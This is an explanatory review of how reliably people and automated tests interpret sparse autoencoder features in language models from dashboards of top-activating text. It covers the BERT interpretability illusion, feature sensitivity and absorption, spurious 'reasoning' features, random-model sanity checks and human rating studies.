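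Real firings are not independent, because a text that mentions a bridge once will probably mention it again. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a feature's pattern remains detectable in the model's activity for some tokens after the feature fires. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often fire at scattered points in a text rather than on neighbouring tokens. Whether adjacent or scattered, firings that share a text tend to fall into fewer windows than independent firings would. If the 10,000 firings came in bursts of five neighbouring tokens, they would touch about 2,250 windows, or 0.7%, and even the 99th percentile would be zero.

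The percentiles also depend on window length, which has no counterpart in photographs. If firings are independent, the same feature is active in 12% of 128-token passages and 40% of 512-token passages. The share of active windows varies even more between features. The GPT-2 feature for words related to dashboards fires on 0.013% of tokens, or about 0.4% of 32-token windows. A Gemma 2 9B feature with almost the same label, "terms related to dashboards and data management", fires on 1.295% of tokens, or about 34% of windows. A query from the 95th percentile would not activate the GPT-2 feature but would activate the Gemma feature fairly strongly.

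For text, the difficulty levels therefore have to refer to active examples only. Paulo and colleagues already do this when they test labels. They rank the texts on which a feature fires, divide them into ten equal groups (activation deciles), and draw ten texts from each. A forced-choice experiment could pair a top-decile text with an inactive one in an easy trial and with a fifth-decile text in a harder one. It would then test whether a text activates the feature separately from how strongly it does.

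### False alarms

Because firings are rare, a reader can also score well and still be wrong about most of the windows they accept. Suppose someone studies the dashboard of the feature in the worked example and then reads 1,000 random windows, about 30 of which are active. If they accept 90% of the active windows and 10% of the inactive ones, they accept 27 active windows and 97 inactive ones. Only 27 of the 124 accepted windows, or about 22%, are active.

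The same reader scores much higher in a typical test. Paulo and colleagues score labels on 100 active and 100 inactive texts, and 90% of the texts this reader accepted from that mix would be active. EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 inactive texts, which would raise the figure to about 96%. In a forced choice between one active and one inactive window, the standard model in psychophysics also predicts about 96% correct, which is higher than people scored with photographs. The reader's knowledge of the feature is the same in all these tests. A forced-choice score is a fair way to compare two kinds of explanation, but it doesn't measure how often a reader will be right about where the feature fires in ordinary text.

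A 10% false-alarm rate is more realistic for some features than for others. Hardly anyone who has seen the dashboard for the Arabic feature would expect the feature to fire on an English news story. But one of Paulo and colleagues' labels is "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and many random windows contain such words. The reader in the example would have to keep false alarms below 3% for half of the accepted windows to be active.

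### Near misses and edited sentences

Random inactive texts are a weak test of whether a reader understands the feature, just as a photograph of a lighthouse is a weak test when the other query shows a spaniel. Few of these texts contain the word "stop", so they rarely reveal that a reader wrongly thinks the feature fires on every "stop". Near misses can reveal this mistake because they resemble the active texts but don't activate the feature, as in "she got off at the next stop" or "please stop shouting". Active texts with "won't" reveal the opposite mistake, which is thinking that the feature fires only after "don't". Near misses are also the most useful replacement for the weakly activating photographs, since a reader who sees them next to the active texts learns which similar texts don't activate the feature.

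One way to find near misses is to look at texts that activate a different feature whose pattern across the neurons is similar. EleutherAI tried this but left the results in an appendix, because two similar features often activate on the same text and the method did not fully account for that. Paulo and colleagues point to other work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

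An experimenter can also edit a text example, for instance by changing "they won't stop for lunch" to "they might stop for lunch", and measure the new activation. Only one word differs, and both sentences are ordinary English. Photographs are harder to edit this cleanly, and the plain squares in the occlusion study are obviously not part of a natural scene. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the squares had confused the network, and found that its five most likely categories still overlapped with the original five for 97.8% of the images. That is reassuring about the network's overall response, but the test is lenient and does not show how a square affects one unit in the middle of the network.

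Text makes it easier to ask people what causes a feature to activate. A participant can see a sentence and an edited version of it, and predict which one activates the feature more. Edits still need care, because replacing "won't" with "might" both removes a negation and makes the sentence less certain, and the feature could depend on either. For future tests of labels, EleutherAI suggested two systematic edits, replacing the highlighted word with a synonym that does not activate the feature and replacing relevant words around it.

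New texts can also fail to activate a feature for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features with clear examples and labels that scored well, but which did not fire on any of the similar passages a language model had written. For three of the eight, the reason may be that these passages began with the words that should have activated the feature. A feature that fires only after some preceding text would stay at zero there, even though a human reader would see a perfect match. Edited versions of real passages avoid this problem because they keep the text before those words.

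Readers of online dashboards can already try edits. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* explains that the site lets users test features on their own sentences because top-activating examples can mislead. A reader will learn more about that feature by typing in three sentences with "stop" than by reading another twenty examples with "don't stop". Participants in the vision experiments could not try edits, so their scores apply to someone who only looks at the examples.

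### Features that match what comes next

A language model's outputs are tokens, just like its inputs, so a feature can be about the next word rather than the text so far. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, such as after "the scandal badly damaged the company's" (an invented example). These texts have little else in common, so a reader who looks for a shared subject may not find one.

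EleutherAI found a more extreme case in a small model called Pythia. The feature fires on function words and punctuation marks, and the labelling model identified no pattern in them. The feature promotes the tokens "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. When given that list, the labelling model revised its answer to include female pronouns. The list of promoted tokens is not always so helpful. For the GPT-2 feature for words related to dashboards, the list begins with "boards" and "board", which complete a word that starts with "dash". For a Gemma 3 feature labelled "dashboard development", the list includes "Resolved" and "tidy" and offers no obvious clue.

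The number of such features depends on the layer. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the weights of features with the model's weights for input and output tokens, without running any text through the model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, features that match a coherent group of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Features that promote a coherent group of output tokens were nearly absent at first but made up more than half of the features in the last layer. The exact shares depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, but the trends across layers held when they changed those thresholds.

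Liu and Deng also switched off some of the features that promote a coherent group of tokens. In 88% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the model's score for the feature's main token more than switching off a comparison feature did. The promoted tokens are therefore informative about what such a feature does. In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that features with poor labels based on their inputs tended slightly to have better labels based on their effects.

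If an experiment drew its features from late layers and showed people only input passages, they would find many of the features hard to understand. They might do much better if they also saw the promoted tokens, which there was no reason to include in the vision experiments. Some features may not be understandable from either display. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which earlier tokens the next layer's attention draws on without matching any recognisable token in the input or the output.

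## When do top-activating sentences give a false picture of a feature?

The best-known warning about top-activating text concerns a neuron rather than an SAE feature. Researchers at Google were looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, the company's 2018 model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for other software to use. They read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from online novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

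Any one of these lists would have convinced most readers that they understood the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) called this an interpretability illusion, meaning that the displayed examples share a clear pattern that does not describe what the neuron responds to in general.

### Random directions look as meaningful as neurons

Neuron 221 might have been an unlucky choice, so the researchers repeated the exercise with randomly selected neurons. They used four corpora totaling 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages (from a question-answering dataset), a broader random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at the marker that starts every input, which is commonly used to represent the whole sentence. Each of the 768 positions is one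 neuron.

They also needed to know how easily people find patterns in sentences that weren't chosen for activating a particular neuron. One comparison used ten sentences drawn at random from a corpus. Another used random directions, each of which gives the 768 neurons random weights and scores a sentence by the weighted sum of its activations. Nobody expects a random direction to represent anything, but it can rank sentences just as a neuron can.

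Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were chosen for how strongly they activated a neuron or a random direction, or simply at random. A topic, phrase or sentence structure counted as a pattern if at least three of the ten sentences shared it.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
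|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. In both cases the patterns covered about seven of the ten sentences, compared with five in sets of randomly chosen sentences. With so few sets, the researchers could have missed a modest difference. But if random directions produce clear patterns four times out of five, a clear pattern is very weak evidence that a neuron represents anything.

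The patterns also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average across the four corpora, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. The 25 sets for neurons are spread over all four corpora, so this average probably comes from few neurons.

### Why the patterns appear

Sentence vectors behave a little like towns on a map. Many of the northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking, while the northernmost towns in Norway are Arctic fishing ports. Someone who saw only one of these lists might conclude that "north" means German-speaking, or that it means fishing. Any other compass bearing would also produce coherent-looking lists, because each country has its own part of the map and neighbouring towns resemble each other.

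The four corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector alone with high accuracy. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region in each corpus, so there is no reason to expect them to have the same content.

That explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the top sentences often sit close together, and that BERT places similar sentences near each other. To test this, they measured how similar each top sentence was to the other top sentences and to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the top ten form a cluster, these two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The overall difference is unlikely to be due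 to chance, although it was statistically significant in only two of the four corpora. The result supports the explanation, but both overlaps are small, and the test doesn't measure how much of the illusion clustering accounts for.

A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons, because a sentence far from the rest can be the most extreme in several directions. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the questions.

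Finally, the annotators read too much into the sentences. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. They did not all see the same sets, but differences between the sets probably can't explain a threefold gap. The annotators' frequent disagreements over random sentences also suggest that they read too much into them.

Some BERT neurons do track something that holds across corpora, but it is a shift in word frequencies too slight to see in ten sentences. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one corpus, about a quarter of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four corpora, when chance would produce almost none. Common words such as "can",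 "is" and "are" had the most trends.

These percentages do not apply directly to feature dashboards. The study used one vector for each whole sentence, so annotators had no highlighted tokens. It also used ordinary neurons, which take a positive or negative value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most text. But annotators' tendency to read too much into examples does not depend on how BERT represents sentences, and dashboards still take their examples from the top of a ranking.

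### Four kinds of error

Suppose the top twenty examples for an SAE feature all come from recipes, and a reader labels it "cooking instructions". The label could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Error | What is really going on | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | The feature fires on recipes for soup and stew, but not for bread or salad | Try other recipes |
| Too narrow | The feature also fires, more weakly, on directions for taking medicine | Look at weaker activations and other corpora |
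| Wrong cause | The feature fires on commands such as "add" and "stir", whatever the subject | Rewrite a recipe as a story in the past tense |
| True of the data but not of the model | The feature fires on recipes, but the model makes no use of it | Switch the feature off and see whether the output changes |

A label that names the wrong cause can predict activations well for a long time, because most recipes contain commands and few other texts contain so many. It fails only on recipes without commands or on commands in other kinds of text. A label that is true of the data but not of the model always predicts activation correctly, so tests that measure only where the feature fires can't expose it.

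Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort failures by source in *DECODE*, a tool for checking labels written by language models. A failure comes from the SAE if a feature fires on texts with nothing in common, or if two features divide one concept with no clear boundary. Other failures come from the labelling model, when its label omits something the examples share, such as a prefix or a tone. A researcher can fix a labelling failure by writing a better label, but has to retrain the SAE to fix a failure in the features.

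### Too narrow: activations outside the top list

The BERT study compared corpora that were each quite uniform, whereas SAE researchers usually rank examples from a broad mixture of text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that such a mixture may avoid the illusion. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that promote one particular next token, such as "go". For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most strongly out of 10,000 from the Pile, a public collection that includes code, books and academic papers. Each of their 50 sets of top passages came from more than one part of the Pile, and most came from three to five parts. A pattern that holds across several kinds of text is stronger evidence than one that holds only for Quora questions. Neo, Cohen and Barez also expect these neurons to behave consistently because each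 one is tied to a single token.

Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all occur in one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this would be common. For 62% of the combinations of a neuron and two corpora, the top ten activations in one corpus were all higher than those in the other, so a top ten drawn from both would contain sentences from only one. Merging the corpora would have hidden the conflict between song titles and dates. Dashboards could easily show a separate list of top examples for each corpus, which would reveal the conflict.

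A feature with two unrelated triggers is particularly hard to detect. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on only about 0.01% of tokens, when the text mentions Socrates or Los Angeles. If the mentions of Socrates activate it more strongly, they may fill the whole dashboard. Testing the label on random text will not help, because the sample will probably contain neither trigger.

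Choosing the test texts from the feature's active examples works better, but not by much if one trigger is rare. Suppose 5% of the active texts are about Los Angeles. A random sample of ten active texts has a 60% chance of containing none of them. A test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts would include two or three Los Angeles texts on average. Someone using the label "Socrates" could get all of those wrong and still score 97% or 98%, even though the label misses one of the feature's two meanings. For this reason, readers who have seen only the top examples may also do worse at some activation deciles than at others.

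Misleading labels may be more common among the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features responsible for the largest share of total activation tended to be less interpretable than the rest. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on an average input. An average interpretability score that counts every feature equally will therefore overstate how interpretable the features are that a researcher is most likely to meet when tracing how a model reached an answer.

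### Too broad: similar texts that do not activate the feature

A feature with twenty top examples about watermelons might fire on almost every mention of watermelons or on only half of them. The dashboard would look the same in both cases, because it shows only texts on which the feature fired. The usual tests of labels don't reveal the difference either, because hardly any of their random inactive texts mention watermelons.

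*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests how often a feature activates on new texts that resemble its activating examples, a rate it calls the feature's sensitivity. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 examples, ten from the top of its activation range and five from the rest, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. They didn't give the model a label for the feature, so a poor label could not explain a failure to activate.

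Most features had high sensitivity. In SAEs with 65,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94, which means a feature failed to fire on about one similar text in 14. In SAEs with a million features, it was between 0.85 and 0.87, which means a feature failed on about one in seven. Sensitivity fell with size in all seven SAE designs the researchers tested, including one intended to avoid the problems of large SAEs.

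Some features fall far below the averages. Among 1,347 features from one of the million-feature SAEs, all with labels that scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, only 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the similar texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A good label score therefore does not guarantee that a feature fires on everything its label describes.

GPT-4.1-mini may have written texts that missed the point of the examples. To check, the researchers showed human judges a feature's activating examples along with one further text, without saying where it came from. This was either another genuine activating example or a text by GPT-4.1-mini that had failed to activate the feature. The judges called 79% of the 62 failed texts and 83% of the genuine ones indistinguishable from the examples, and called only one failed text unrelated. At least one of the researchers helped with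 the judging, and there were only 24 genuine texts. Still, people could hardly tell the two groups apart, so a reader of the dashboard would have expected the feature to fire on both.

The true figures may be worse, because the researchers left out many features. They kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of its examples after each was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activation. These rules excluded 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. Features that depend on distant text were especially likely to fail the second rule.

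One cause of low sensitivity is the way SAEs are trained. Suppose one feature represents mathematics and another represents algebra, and their patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. A sentence about algebra contains both patterns, so each feature has an activation of 1, and training penalises the total of 2. If the algebra feature's pattern combined the two and still had length 1, that feature could represent the sentence alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction would be just as good and the penalty lower, so training favours a mathematics feature that stays at zero on algebra. Researchers call this feature absorption. A reader who sees calculus and geometry on the mathematics feature's dashboard has no reason to suspect that the feature doesn't activate on algebra.

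In absorption, the exceptions at least have something in common. Kim and colleagues describe a worse case, in which two features each fire on an arbitrary selection of mathematical terms. Each dashboard looks clear, and a reader of either one would label the feature "mathematics". The reader would discover that neither feature covers all of mathematics only by comparing the two.

### Wrong cause: words that accompany reasoning

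Highlighting shows which token a feature fired on, but a single token can have many roles. Zhang and Wang give the example of "Socrates" in a short argument about whether Socrates is mortal. A feature that fires there could be responding to the word, to names in general, to the subject of a sentence, to a capital letter or to the logical argument as a whole. They contrast this with a patch of a photograph showing a dog's ear. The patch could matter because of its shape, colour or texture, or because it is an ear, but these possibilities are few and closely related. Zhang and Wang's comparison is an argument, not an experimental result, and people in the occlusion experiment found causes hard to identify in photographs too. But it does suggest that a mistake about the cause will usually be more serious for text.

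Reasoning features are a good test case because language models usually write characteristic phrases when they reason step by step, such as "wait" and "let's break this down". Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by finding features that are much more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, asked whether features found this way respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

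They selected the 100 strongest candidate reasoning features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. The researchers included small effects in these figures and counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations they examined most closely, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect. Many supposed reasoning features therefore react strongly to a few words in text without any reasoning.

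For 248 of the features that did not react to inserted words, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, look for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what each feature responded to and wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. One example is a product review that begins "Okay, the biggest issue with this coffee machine is the noise". Gemini also reworded passages of reasoning to keep the meaning but change the style. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original passages, and a reworded passage counted if it produced less than 5%. Within ten rounds, Gemini found counterexamples of both kinds for every feature. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to the formal wording of textbook problems.

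The result of zero out of 248 is less sweeping than it sounds. Ma and colleagues required a genuine reasoning feature to stay active under any rewording that kept the logic, and Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. Given ten attempts, a writer could probably find counterexamples to the one-line labels of many undisputed features. The researchers also point out that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, or that one feature could combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning. Still, the labels' failure matters in practice, because someone who used one of these features to detect reasoning would get false alarms from chatty product reviews and miss arguments written in a plain style.

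Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. Suppose the model's activity during reasoning has two parts. One is a fixed cue of size 1 that lies along a single direction, such as the presence of "wait". The other is the varied content of the reasoning. It also has size 1 overall, but it is spread over many directions. If the SAE's patterns match these directions exactly, the best amount z for a direction in which the activity has size h is the one that minimises

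(h − z)² + λ|z|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is to shrink h towards zero by λ/2, and to use zero if h is smaller than that. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Content spread evenly over four directions has a size of 0.5 in each and shrinks to 0.3. But content spread over 100 directions has a size of about 0.1 in each, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so almost all of it disappears. The SAE keeps the cue and loses the reasoning. This is an idealised case, since a real SAE has to learn its patterns, and the researchers present it as a motivation for their experiments and not as a model of training.

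### True of the data but not of the model

A label that predicts a feature's activations perfectly may still reveal little about what the model has learned. The clearest demonstration uses models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on both the random models and the originals. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and used the labels to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in new passages.

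In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. A random network turns each token into a consistent pattern of numbers, even though it can't have learned about bridges or grammar. An SAE can therefore find features that fire on particular tokens, and a label such as "the word 'river'" will be accurate for them. When the researchers gave tokens a new random pattern at every occurrence, scores dropped close to chance, which supports this explanation.

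The top examples did differ in how many tokens the activation was spread over. In the random models, it tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens, with little change from layer to layer. In the trained models, it spread over more tokens in later layers, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. A dashboard full of different words with a common meaning is therefore better evidence of learning than one that repeats a single word. The gap in label scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing.

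The random component can also be in the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. They tested labels for 200 features from each SAE on Gemma, using 50 active and 50 random inactive texts per feature. In one version, every feature's pattern had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction. Labels for this version were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE of the same design.

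This restriction still allows a lot of learning. A pattern with a similarity of 0.8 to a random direction can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a meaningful one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the similarity between two random directions in this model, which is typically about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each feature fires, could also learn freely, and the label test depends only on when the feature fires.

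The version most relevant to a dashboard reader kept the encoder's weights random and fixed. Training could change a feature's firing threshold and the pattern it adds to the SAE's output, but not the kind of text that pushes it towards firing, so these features are similar to the random directions in the BERT study. About 30% of these features had labels that could be used to tell active from inactive texts with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In the BERT study, 82% of random directions had a pattern that convinced both annotators. The two studies used different models and different kinds of judge, and the 70% cut-off is arbitrary. But the comparison suggests that testing labels by prediction would reject many random directions that would pass on impressions alone. It also shows that a fair number would still pass, at least when the inactive texts are random rather than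 near misses.

Labels may also be accurate even when the SAE gives a poor account of what is inside the model. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four designs of SAE on it. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, nearly all of them among the most common. Features may be easier or harder to recover in real models, since nobody knows what the true features are. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

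Interventions are the natural remedy, but they need to target the feature in question. In one test by Korznikov and colleagues, software swapped feature activations between two cities to try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. SAEs with near-random patterns scored 0.73, and ordinary ones scored 0.72. However, the software had learned from training examples which of many thousands of features to swap, so a good score shows only that some combination of features can make such a change. To find out whether the model uses a particular feature as its label implies, a researcher has to change that feature alone, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic feature.

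## How have people rated the interpretability of features from dashboards?

In most human studies of feature dashboards, raters read a dashboard and judge whether the feature makes sense, either with a score or by answering yes, maybe or no. They have rated SAE features clearly higher than neurons but have seen little difference between kinds of SAE. Raters did not have to predict a feature's activation on new text, so the ratings measure how clear a dashboard looks and don't show whether the reader has understood the feature.

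### Features compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues set the pattern for later studies. Their only rater was Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had helped write the scoring rules. He scored features and neurons from their small model without knowing which was which.

The researchers thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing until the reader sees their weaker activations. They therefore divided each unit's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored intervals separately. Weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones, so this method still shows a larger share of strong activations than a random sample of active texts would.

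Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the promoted tokens and from examples across all the intervals. He then gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the highlighted tokens fitted it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (0 to 3)
- whether any promoted tokens that did not fit had clearly different effect sizes from those that did (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

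The maximum score is 14, because the one extra point is available only when a feature has already lost a point for promoted tokens that fit poorly.

He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or two to three per unit. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but called this cut-off very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones.

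The annotators in the BERT study, by contrast, usually found a pattern in a neuron's top sentences. They studied a different model and applied a looser standard, but Jermyn also saw examples with weaker activations. He would probably have scored the neurons much higher if he had seen only their top examples.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared features with neurons in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They call their raters crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, a group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each unit, a rater saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was switched off, and a series of shaded passages. The rater then described the unit and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

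Some of the units were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on one of two tasks. One task was verb agreement, such as choosing "does" over "do" after "the athlete that the managers like". The other was telling whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse.

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
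| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher than neurons in every row. The biography task's score is probably high partly because many of the features involved simply respond to gendered pronouns or names. That score is consistent with Zhang and Wang's finding that the features with the largest share of total activation tend to be less interpretable, because a feature can matter a lot for one narrow task and rarely fire elsewhere.

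Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a topic, such as politics, and missed a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the scores for the verb agreement features, since a feature can follow a clear pattern and still get a low rating if raters miss it.

### One kind of SAE compared with another

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced an SAE design that determines separately whether a feature is active and how active it is. To test whether the features were still understandable, five expert raters judged 150 features from a Pythia model and seven judged 192 from Google's Gemma 7B. About half came from the new design and half from ordinary SAEs.

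Raters saw the features in random order and did not know which type of SAE, layer or part of the model each came from, except that a debugging problem let them recognise features from Gemma's attention layers. They looked for an explanation of each feature's behaviour, particularly on its strongest examples, wrote it down, and chose "yes", "maybe" or "no" for whether the feature was interpretable.

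The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They paired each Gated feature with an ordinary one that the same person had rated from the same layer and part of the model, so a generous rater would raise both scores. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A difference of that size would arise if the Gated feature were one category higher in about one pair in eight and the rest were tied. The p-value was .060, just above the usual threshold of .05, and the researchers concluded only that Gated features were at least comparable to ordinary ones.

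The same team's next design, the JumpReLU SAE, sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared it with Gated SAEs and with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features at each token. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, giving 405 ratings. They saw summary statistics and examples from the full activation range, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was mostly monosemantic (responding to one thing).

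All three designs received a similar mix of answers. With 135 ratings per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but its results make a large loss of interpretability unlikely. The researchers warn that they don't know how closely such ratings track the qualities that make an SAE useful.

### The share of features that people call interpretable

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted an absolute figure for interpretability. Two of them together reviewed 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs, looking at the top 20 examples, a random selection of weaker ones and the promoted tokens. For each top example, the dashboard also marked the earlier tokens that had contributed most to the activation. A reader would have a good chance of noticing the "don't" before "stop" in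 a display like this.

The two raters called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones. On average, 80% of the features in GPT-2 small met this standard, ranging from 60% to 97% across layers, as did 66% of those in the one SAE trained on Gemma 2B. Because a sample of 30 features is small, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest-scoring layer is wide, from 41% to 77%. Kissane and colleagues expected errors in both directions, since they might have been overconfident about some features and missed abstract patterns in others.

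This 80% isn't comparable with the average of 52.8 out of 100 for random features in Pythia-70M. The two groups of raters used different scales, standards and displays, any of which could account for the gap, so comparisons within a study are much safer.

### Watching people use dashboards

Usability studies give participants more time and freedom. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a pilot with five doctoral students who already knew about SAEs. In two-hour video calls, they learned to use a dashboard tool and then spent 30 minutes exploring a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Their scores on a standard usability questionnaire averaged 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". The questionnaire measures how easy the tool is to use, so participants could rate it highly and still misread the features it displays.

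The interviews were more informative. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that participants often asked to see the whole article, because some snippets lacked the context they needed to understand a feature. The tool had a box for testing new text, but a snippet pasted into it might not activate the feature as it had in the full article. Some participants doubted the quality of the SAEs, partly because they could not reproduce certain features' behaviour with their own test sentences. The researchers concluded that users need better ways to check their understanding. A study of five students can't show how common these failures are, but raters who never test a sentence would not discover them.

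*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a similar tool and a user study with 12 computer science students that focused on how useful each part of the tool was. In one example, a user looking for superhero features found one with a promising neighbour. Testing showed that the neighbour fired for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules.

### Who the raters are and whether they agree

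Authors rated the features themselves in two of the studies above. The other raters were mostly researchers too, and none of the papers mentions recruiting people from outside the field. The groups of raters were also small. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a blog post about an earlier Anthropic study of neurons, noted that the study seemed to have only three evaluators and expressed hope for a repeat with more.

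Blinding helps when comparing features with neurons, because a rater who hopes that features are interpretable will be generous to both if they can't tell which is which. Even with blinding, an overall figure such as 80% depends on how strict the raters were. Blinding can also fail, for example if a rater recognises a neuron because it is active on far more tokens than a typical feature.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models rated 75 dashboards, each with 15 top examples. To limit the influence of firing rates, the study hid them from the judges and chose features with similar rates from each of three designs. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.74. They found a concept label for every feature from the ordinary SAE and for 84% of those from the most compressed design. Finding a label for every feature is weaker evidence of interpretability than it may seem, because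 people also find patterns in the top examples of random directions.

Few of the human studies report whether raters agreed. Bricken and colleagues had one rater, and Kissane and colleagues' two raters worked together. In the Gated study, only one person rated each feature, so agreement couldn't be measured. Agreement matters because, as the BERT study found, some people see patterns much more readily than others.

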